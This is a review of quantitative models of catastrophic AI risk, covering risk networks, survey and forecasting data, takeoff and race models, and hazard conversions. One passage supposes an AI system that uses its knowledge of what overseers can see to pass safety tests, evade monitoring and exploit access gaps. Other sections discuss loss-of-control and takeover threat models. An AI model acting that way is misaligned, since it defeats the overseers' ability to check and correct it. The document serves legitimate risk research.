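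Suppose a regulator will order an audit if there is more than a 15% chance that phishing with a new AI system will cause $1 billion of losses next year. There is a 20% chance that the system can write convincing personal messages on a large scale. The chance of losses that large is 30% if it can and 5% if it can't, or 10% overall. The system then passes a test that capable systems pass 90% of the time and others 10% of the time. The chance that it is capable rises to 69%, which raises the chance of such losses to about 22%, so the regulator orders the audit.

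*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, whose authors include developers of all three methods, compares SaferAI's approach with this one.

| | SaferAI's scenarios | Jackson and colleagues' networks |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Records of past attacks, AI test scores, and expert estimates for each step of an attack | Evidence about AI abilities and defences, and expert estimates of how they affect one another |
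| What comes out | A range for yearly damage, and the steps that contribute most | The probability of crossing a threshold |
| Main use | Deciding which safeguards to work on first | Deciding when to require a pause or an audit |
| Main weakness | Each model covers one typical attack against a fixed defence | Standard networks can't contain feedback loops, and large ones need too many probabilities |

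The difference is more about purpose than mathematics, since SaferAI's models are also simple Bayesian networks. The last weakness gets worse quickly as an event depends on more others. If it depends on ten, each of which either happens or doesn't, modelers have to estimate 1,024 separate probabilities from little data.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose an AI system can cause a disaster only by getting past three barriers: a safety test before release, monitoring while it runs, and limits on what it can access. Each barrier fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the barriers always fail together, the figure is 10%, a hundred times higher.

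Even if only a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, that cause alone produces a disaster 1% of the time. Separate failures that happen to coincide add a little less than 0.1%, for a total of about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the risk if all failures were independent.

With AI, the risk tends to be closer to 10% because one ability can help the system at every step. A system that is good at working out what its overseers can see might use that ability to behave well during the safety test, avoid the monitoring and find gaps in its access limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. In a nuclear plant, by contrast, a burst pipe that disables the cooling system has no skill that would also help it breach the containment building.

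SaferAI accounts for some of this dependence in its models by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has, given what the AI can do. But most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Estimating every correlation soon becomes impractical, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45. This is a good reason to prefer models with fewer parameters, even if they leave out some detail.

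### Checking a model without a catastrophe

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Modellers can still change each input to see which ones affect the result, though a model may pass this check and still be wrong. Experiments can test single steps in a risk model. For instance, researchers could give some novice hackers access to an AI system and compare their success with the risk model's estimate for that step.

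Some participants worried about using simulated experts, because the method is new and has little evidence behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the method relies on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. Participants also expected the field to need several models with different structures. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a company needs to know. Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release is harder, because a set of scenarios, like Carlsmith's premises, probably gives only a lower bound on the risk.

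### Disasters that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows from insurance to deal with harms that nobody has thought of yet. Its precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of explosive, the direction of the wind and the neighbourhoods affected.

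Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams regularly write AI disaster scenarios in similar detail. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would estimate the probability and cost of each one, and decision-makers would combine the results. Estimates based only on past events leave out disasters that haven't happened yet. Writing scenarios identifies some of these, so that someone can at least try to quantify them. It may also calm exaggerated fears, if a frightening idea turns out to need an implausible series of events.

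The simplest version of their mathematics assumes that disasters happen at random but at a steady average rate, each with its own loss. If a type of disaster happens once every 50 years on average and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it seems, because insurers were asked how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that was. Underwriters have no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Insured losses are also a poor measure of human extinction, because nobody would survive to file claims.

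*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out what would have to happen for a failure to become permanent, but doesn't give a probability of extinction. It distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In one sequence, an AI system causes harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and recovery fails. Disempowerment could also happen gradually, without any disaster, if people handed over more and more decisions and lost the means to take them back.

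Each step needs its own evidence, so showing that AI could cause a severe disaster doesn't establish that it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but note that neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Their caution is reasonable, but it means their analysis can show where two people disagree and not how much the disagreement matters.

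### Loss of control and the EU code

These methods work best for bounded misuse, such as ransomware, where analysts can count past attacks and use a standard list of the steps attackers take. Loss of control has no comparable record of past cases and no standard list of steps. Murray and colleagues intend SaferAI's method to cover loss of control eventually, but have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

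Researchers don't agree on a definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some definitions cover only cases with no clear way to regain control, while others include episodes that people could end. They propose separating minor deviations, serious but containable events, and permanent catastrophes such as extinction, but they don't estimate how likely each is.

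Legal requirements for AI risk assessment have developed faster than the methods for meeting them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit, under Measure 3.3, to model the systemic risks of their most advanced systems, including loss of control. The code requires "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify them. California's Senate Bill 53 is more specific about the outcome, and requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

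*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. American aviation rules already set such a limit by requiring that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A similar limit for loss of control would be of little use until regulators specified which events counted, because one company could report the chance of a brief, containable incident and another the chance of a permanent catastrophe.

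## Surveys and forecasting panels

Many of the models described so far, including Froolow's and SaferAI's, take some of their numbers from survey answers. These answers are also the figures the public hears most often. If a survey question is ambiguous, so is the output of any model that uses the answers to it.

### Slow progress and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events. The number of respondents varies, and *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, and the largest group worked at policy think tanks.

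In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. Panellists answered once on the assumption that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and is then only a capable assistant. They answered again on the assumption of rapid progress, with AI by then matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

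| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way helps locate disagreements. Suppose two people accept the last row of the table and ignore any scenario in between. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance, so her estimate of the overall risk by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The other gives it an 80% chance and gets 8.4%. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, which they can check in 2030. News about the speed of progress, such as METR's estimate in November that it had roughly doubled at Anthropic, should change their overall figures but not necessarily the ones in the table.

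Combining the columns requires a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events, and it at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who is nearly certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers 30%, and so does one who thinks this only slightly more likely than not. Neither answer means that slow progress has a 30% chance. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that it revised its report after critics pointed this out.

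The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. The risk under slow progress may rise from 0.08% to 2% largely because AI progress could speed up later. The table also doesn't show how much a government would reduce the risk by slowing AI down, because a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where a government slows it.

The panel also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If the 2% risk from AI in that scenario is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. That leaves around 5% for all other causes in both scenarios. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it suggests that experts mostly add the risk from AI to a fixed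 risk from other causes. Some rejected this separation in their written comments, arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with war, disease and other threats that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

### Experts and superforecasters

The institute had asked about the same threshold and deadline before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* introduced the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions and tried to change one another's minds between June and October 2022. These were the median estimates for AI by 2100, with no assumption about the speed of progress:

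| Outcome | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and later structured debates between the two groups did not close the gap.

The tournament's 12% is higher than the 10% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 even when they assumed rapid progress. The two groups of experts are different, so the gap does not show that experts have become less worried. In the tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

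Answers from the same people at two dates are better evidence of a change of mind than answers from different people. LEAP's members have twice rated how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. But a large effect on society can be good or bad, so the two groups could agree about its size and still disagree about the danger.

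### Does a good record help?

Superforecasters earned that title by accurately forecasting questions that could be checked within months or a few years. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

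This is a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, which is part of the dispute about risk. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction when they assumed that AI as transformative as AGI would arrive. But over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, for example.

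The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. With so few questions, it could have missed a modest one. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which rewarded predicting little change. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Someone who applied that rule to human extinction would be right every year until it happened, so a good record on such questions is weak evidence about the risk.

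More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. For one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

### Different events under one name

In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals, the largest such group to have answered a question about existential risk. The survey asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but this can't be compared with LEAP's figures because the question had no deadline and covered different events.

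| What happens | More than 10% of people die | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed virus kills a billion people in two years, and society recovers | Yes | No | No |
| AI takes permanent control and kills nobody | No | No | Yes |
| AI kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because of the first two rows, neither outer column limits the other. A person could assign 10% to mass death and 1% to disempowerment, or the reverse, without contradiction.

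A forecaster's estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on which event the question names. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* reproduces an early breakdown by Peter Wildeford, who gave AI about a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Of that total, 13 percentage points came from an AI system taking sole control of the world, 7 from people using AI in ways that led to terrible treatment of animals or digital minds, 4 from a group of people seizing power with AI, and only 1.2 from human extinction. Wildeford could have answered 25% to a survey question about existential catastrophe and 1% to one about extinction, though many readers would take the two questions to be the same.

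The threshold for a catastrophe varies just as widely. The median expert in LEAP's ninth wave put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. The figure for a tenth of humanity dying by then was between 1% and 5%. *New paper*, a post about a survey of 272 experts, sets its threshold between these two, at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts saw more than a 10% chance of an outcome that bad within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it were costly enough, so these estimates are less alarming than they may seem next to LEAP's 1% by 2030.

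Other polls don't produce a probability. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many voters felt they could do nothing about it, or perhaps answering "likely" was less precise than giving a 60% chance would have been.

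A poll about "AI risks" may have nothing to do with extinction. In September 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of finance experts whether investment in AI was concentrating risk in the economy. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions p(doom) in its opening lines and then turns to overvalued shares and firms that lend money to their own customers. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) gives some of the replies. Steve Kaplan of Chicago agreed that risk was concentrated but thought the expected benefits easily justified it. Stanford's John Cochrane disagreed because he considers wars and financial crises more dangerous than a bad bet on one industry.

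### Round numbers and missing answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of its question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for a version with a 100-year limit, and 10% for a version in which the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so their probability from that cause alone can't be higher than their probability from AI overall.

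Naming a specific cause may raise people's estimates by making a disaster easier to imagine. But people also prefer round numbers, and few answer 7%. If 51 out of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 10%, the median becomes 10%. A difference between published medians of 5% and 10% may therefore reflect a very small difference in opinion.

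Members of the public are far more sensitive to the format of a question. In a survey connected with the Persuasion Tournament, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When the institute showed people examples of rare events in a follow-up and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. People probably lean towards whole numbers between 1 and 99 on a percentage scale and towards tiny odds after seeing a list of very rare events, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what the public believes.

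Some surveys directly limit the answers people can give. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes a survey by Randle and Eckersley whose lowest option was 1%, so a person who thought the chance was one in a million could not say so. Greenberg offered eighteen options, six of them below 1%. He put the same wording to two samples of more than 200 people each and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%.

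Researchers who work on AI should be more at ease with small probabilities, but those who answer a survey may not be typical. Only 17% of the people invited to AI Impacts' 2022 survey took part. If those 17% gave an average risk of 16%, and the other 83% would have averaged 2%, the average for everyone would be about 4%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers one version of this worry by pointing out that in 2023 at least 95% of participants answered some version of each type of question that mentioned extinction, so sceptics who began the survey did not generally skip those questions. That figure excludes the people who ignored the invitation, who could be less worried than the rest or just busier.

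### Asking the machines

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey of 241 language models from 33 developers, using the general version of AI Impacts' question. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning levels, without web access. Each answer included a probability, a range, a likely cause and a short explanation.

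| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The 241 judgements are more like those of people who have read the same articles than independent estimates, so their agreement gives little reason to move anyone's estimate towards 10%. If they were independent, their average would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. The models were trained on much of the same human writing, which probably included published answers to this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also train the models in how to respond to sensitive topics, and many of the models come from the same few companies.

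Kauk found that the typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which simple repetition doesn't obviously explain. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates might come from better analysis of the danger, or only from having absorbed more of what worried people have written. Newer models did not give higher estimates, but their estimates varied less. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

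SaferAI replaced human experts with ones simulated by language models for most of its cyberattack models. A modeller who relied on simulated experts alone could easily mistake their narrow range of answers for certainty about the risk.

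## Which variables the models share

Survey answers are inputs to other models, and some models' results could be too. The table shows which variables each kind of model takes as given (input), calculates (output) or leaves out (absent). A variable is marked absent only if no model of that kind includes it. "Both" means the variable is an input in one place and an output in another.

| | Decomposition | Takeover | Growth | Growth with extinction | Race | Engineering | Survey |
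|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome counted | Existential catastrophe | AI gains control | None | Extinction | Shared disaster | Deaths or damage | Varies |
| Probability of that outcome | Output | Output | Absent | Input | Both | Output | Output |
| Horizon | Input | Absent | Absent | Both | Output | Input | Input |
| Arrival date of advanced AI | Input | Absent | Output | Output | Absent | Absent | Both |
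| Returns to research | Absent | Absent | Input | Absent | Input | Absent | Absent |
| Length of takeoff period | Absent | Absent | Output | Absent | Both | Absent | Absent |
| State and step risk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Input | Input | Absent | Absent |
| Chance of misalignment | Input | Both | Absent | Input | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Yield of safety work | Input | Input | Input | Input | Input | Absent | Absent |
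| Number of rivals | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Input | Absent | Absent |
| Value placed on survival | Absent | Absent | Absent | Input | Input | Absent | Absent |

The models mostly cover different parts of the problem. Growth models calculate the length of the takeoff period, which Gan's race model takes as given. Carlsmith's first premise requires a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, which the AI Futures Model produces. Jones assumes a chance of extinction, and decompositions are used to estimate something close to it. Models that supply one another's inputs can all be right or all be wrong, unlike two theories of the minimum wage that predict different job losses, which can't both be right.

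A variable that only one kind of model includes may still matter a great deal. In Gan's race model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. None of the other kinds of model includes the number of companies as a variable.

Some rows also group quantities that differ. The arrival date is a forecast in the AI Futures Model, but in Bostrom's model it is the date when people should launch superintelligence. "Returns to research" has at least three meanings. Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train a model. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends instead on how efficiently a finished model operates, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar. Gan's model has no r. Gan instead assumes that, with the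 same computing power, AI does research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

### Converting to a yearly hazard

Probabilities over different periods can be put on one scale by asking what constant hazard would produce them:

yearly hazard = −ln(1 − P) ÷ number of years.

For Carlsmith's original estimate, P is 5% and the period runs from April 2021 to the start of 2070, so the hazard is 0.0513 ÷ 48.7, or about 0.11% a year.

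| Estimate | Probability and period | Constant yearly hazard | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5% by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1% |
| Jones | None: the hazard is assumed | 1% | 10% |
| Gan, racing at full speed | 75% in 18 months | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A hazard of 92% a year means a 60% chance of catastrophe within a year. The highest hazard in the table is more than 800 times the lowest.

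Jones's figure is only an illustration, which an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, introduces with the words "Let's assume".

### Why much of the spread is not disagreement

The estimates cover different events. Carlsmith counts only events that drastically reduce the value of the futures open to civilisation. He allows a 5% chance that permanent disempowerment would not qualify, for instance because the AI systems in charge want a good future. Gan's 75% covers any irreversible loss of control, regardless of what follows. The expert panel counts the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, even if humans never lose control. The hazards in the first two rows are similar only by coincidence. Jones counts extinction, and Lashkari asks whether the same framework should cover catastrophes that people survive, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of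 power.

The estimates also assume different conditions. Carlsmith's 5% allows for the possibility that nobody can build dangerous AI by 2070. If his first three premises are true, his other figures give 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. Gan's 75% assumes that AI has already automated coding and that companies then develop it at full speed. The panel's 10% assumes rapid progress by 2030. For slow progress, the panel estimates 2%, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.03% a year.

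The same probability implies very different annual hazards depending on the period it covers. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan uses the same 25% as a low-end case for the 18-month takeoff period, and argues that this is cautious because a probability that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that doesn't. A 25% probability is a hazard of 0.37% a year when spread over the 77 years of the original forecast, but 19% a year when spread over 18 months.

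A constant hazard also doesn't show when the risk is highest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff period in much the same way as the race paper. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 by the end of the period, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. The model counts no risk after that, on the assumption that AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. Its ten-year probability is therefore 75%, and the figure of over 99.9% in the table is an artefact of the conversion.

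The panel's answers imply a much flatter pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's median figures for rapid progress work out to roughly 0.22% a year through 2030, 0.21% a year from then until 2050, and 0.11% a year for the rest of the century.

Some disagreement remains after these adjustments. In the panel's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, which is roughly when Gan's takeoff period ends. If the chance of takeover in that scenario were 75%, the panel's 10% could be right only if at most about one in seven takeovers killed a tenth of humanity by 2100. If regulation cut the chance of takeover to 40%, the limit would be one in four. Anyone who expects most takeovers to kill that many people has to reject either the panel's 10% or these takeover probabilities.

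### From returns to research to the chance of catastrophe

One model's output is often another's input, so it should be possible to chain them. The returns to research would determine the length of takeoff, which would determine how long people are exposed to dangerous systems, and that exposure would determine the probability of catastrophe.

For the first step, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the time until software quality becomes infinite in the feedback equation:

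T* = 1 ÷ (β × (r − 1) × g),

where g is the growth rate of software quality at the start. With Chan and colleagues' parameters and a g equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, T* is 16.65 months. (The 19 months given earlier comes from requiring the first doubling to take the full 4.5 months, although growth is already speeding up by then.) Nothing real becomes infinite, so the chain needs another end point. Suppose that the takeoff period ends when software is improving ten times as fast as it was at the start. In this equation that happens after 90% of T*, or 15 months.

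The next step depends on the type of risk, because only state risk grows with time. Over Gan's 18-month takeoff period, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, half from state risk and half from step risk. If AI took twice as long to pass through every level of capability, the state half would double and the step half would stay the same, so the cumulative hazard would rise to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 88%. If all the danger were state risk, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same slowdown would raise the probability to 94%.

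But the extra months also give safety researchers more time. Gan assumes that each month of their work reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. If that continues throughout the longer takeoff, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.57 and the probability to 43%. The table shows both steps, with β at 1.01 and Gan's hazards at each capability level held fixed.

| Returns to research, r | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe if extra time adds safety knowledge | Chance if safety knowledge depends only on AI's capability |
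|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 9 months | 87% | 65% |
| 1.32 | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 1.16 | 36 months | 43% | 88% |

All three values of r are within the range of published central estimates. If we knew the true value, we would know how long the takeoff period lasts, but not whether a longer one is safer. Slower progress cuts the cumulative hazard by more than half in the third column but makes catastrophe more likely in the last column.

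To check the results, Gan varies the takeoff period from 9 to 36 months, but each time adjusts the hazards so that development at full speed still carries a 75% risk. This is a sensible way to test whether the conclusions about racing hold under a different timetable, but it can't show how the timetable affects the danger, because the adjustment removes that effect.

Some steps in the chain are poorly supported even before it reaches the hazard. Nobody has shown that AI surpasses human experts at the point where software progress has accelerated tenfold, and there is no known way to convert Gan's capability scale, which runs from 0 to 1 between two milestones, into software quality. Gan also lets computing power grow, while the feedback equation holds it fixed. Li and colleagues treat progress as a series of improvements that arrive at random, so the timing is uncertain even if r is known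 exactly. In that case, the middle 90% of their results for T* runs from 13 to 21 months when each improvement raises quality by 10%, and from 10 to 32 months when each one doubles it.

### The missing link

Five of the seven kinds of model require a value for how much danger safety work removes, but none of them calculates it. They also measure it in different ways. Jones uses the share of extinction risk that spending a given fraction of GDP on safety would remove. EleutherAI uses the time developers need to halve known misbehaviour, and Fudenberg and Koh use the speed of safety research relative to the fastest possible AI development.

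Two of the measures can be compared directly. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at 8.3% a month removes about 64% of the later hazard, while in one of Bostrom's examples a year of research removes 10% of the remaining risk. Neither figure comes from data. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a year's delay would reduce it to about 40% in Gan's model and 67.5% in Bostrom's example.

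Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. The 8.3% is the value that makes a 12-month pause lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 75% and 40% come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where the 40% describes a system in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan assumes that this system can be modelled as a pause, and also assumes how hazard rises with capability.

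*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much depends on this number. A regulator promises to keep the industry's hazard below about 4.9% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final system would alone carry a hazard 57 times that ceiling, so safety researchers have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all the industry's computing power, each halving would take them 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, and they have 30 months before the deadline. If their work is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The 57% figure is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan constructs a policy that keeps both promises, but only if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value.

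Li and colleagues give oversight its own version of the feedback equation, in which a fixed share of AI labour works on oversight and the rest on capabilities. As the explosion approaches, oversight falls ever further behind if its λ − β is less than that of capabilities research, which is 0.39 on Chan and colleagues' figures. A larger fixed share delays this but doesn't prevent it. This result is a good reason to measure how quickly safety ideas get harder to find, as well as how much companies spend on looking for them. It still doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because converting the ratio of oversight to capability into a hazard would require a measured relation between capability, safety work and hazard.

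### When models share a judgement

Gan's two papers both start from a 75% chance of catastrophe in an 18-month takeoff period. In one, a common rule on research lowers it to 6%. In the other, a policy of doing safety research first lowers it to 8%. Both papers took the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% from the same blog post, so they are not two independent findings that the danger is very high and mostly avoidable. The post says that AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

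Repeating an estimate adds no evidence. Suppose we think high and low risk are equally likely, and we consult an assessor who picks the right one 70% of the time. If she says "high", our probability of high risk should rise to 70%. If a second, equally good assessor independently agrees, it should rise to 84%. If the second assessor only copied the first, it should stay at 70%, even if the copy came with elaborate equations.

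Some other estimates also agree because they share a source. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' parameters, so their 16.65 months is close to Chan and colleagues' 17 months. Gan describes the 4.9% monthly ceiling, about 1.6% for each of three companies, as close to the 1% that AI Futures Project suggests, but Gan derives the ceiling from a model fitted to that project's numbers. Gan cites one estimate from a different source. In a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt also gave 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. This is better evidence than a copied figure, but it is still a judgement, and other people's work on the same problem may have influenced it.

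Results that don't depend on the shared judgement deserve more trust. When Gan replaces the 75% with 25%, 10% or 5% and adjusts the ceiling to match, the minimum productivity of safety research stays at 57%, so we can't use it to determine which of those risks is right.

### The first three conditions

The minimum-wage debate became tractable once economists measured the same outcome in the same way, expressed it as a unitless number, and had rival theories that predicted different values for it. Models of AI catastrophe lack a common outcome. The four estimates converted to a yearly hazard are for four different events, none of which has been observed. Estimates that do share an outcome, such as Gan's two, also tend to share inputs.

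The yearly hazard does less to meet the second condition than the own-wage elasticity does. The elasticity adjusts for how much each minimum-wage rise affected pay, whereas the yearly hazard divides by calendar time, which isn't what makes AI dangerous. A year in which AI hardly improves counts the same as one that contains most of a takeoff period. The share of hazard that a year of safety work removes is a better candidate, and it is the only number on which Gan and Bostrom can be compared directly.

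The third condition holds only in places. For example, growth models disagree about whether r is above 1. The chain from r to catastrophe contains another real conflict. If safety knowledge builds up with time, a longer takeoff period should lower the cumulative hazard, but if safety knowledge depends only on AI's capability, a longer takeoff period should raise the hazard. These are opposite predictions about one quantity, as in the dispute over jobs in New Jersey, but nobody yet has data equivalent to payroll records to test them.

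## Testing the models against evidence

AI research's closest equivalent to payroll records is probably the internal data that METR's staff saw at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis the way economists redid each other's work on New Jersey's restaurants.

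### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. This matters because growth in computing power also confounds the estimates of r.

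If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. If progress normally comes half from computing power and half from better software, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and there are no extra experiments, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra puts the figure at perhaps 10, because the easiest ideas are already gone, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

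The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the weight given to labour in software research. A weight of 70% instead of 50% would give a factor of about 5. Self-reports are also unreliable, and people may be answering a different question. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI, because the time saved can be much larger than the value gained. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a handy dashboard in minutes that they would never have spent days on otherwise.

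Experiments have found far smaller effects. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) began a follow-up that August, in which tasks took 18% less time with AI for 10 programmers from the first study and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the speedup, because the experiment was missing the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided any that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

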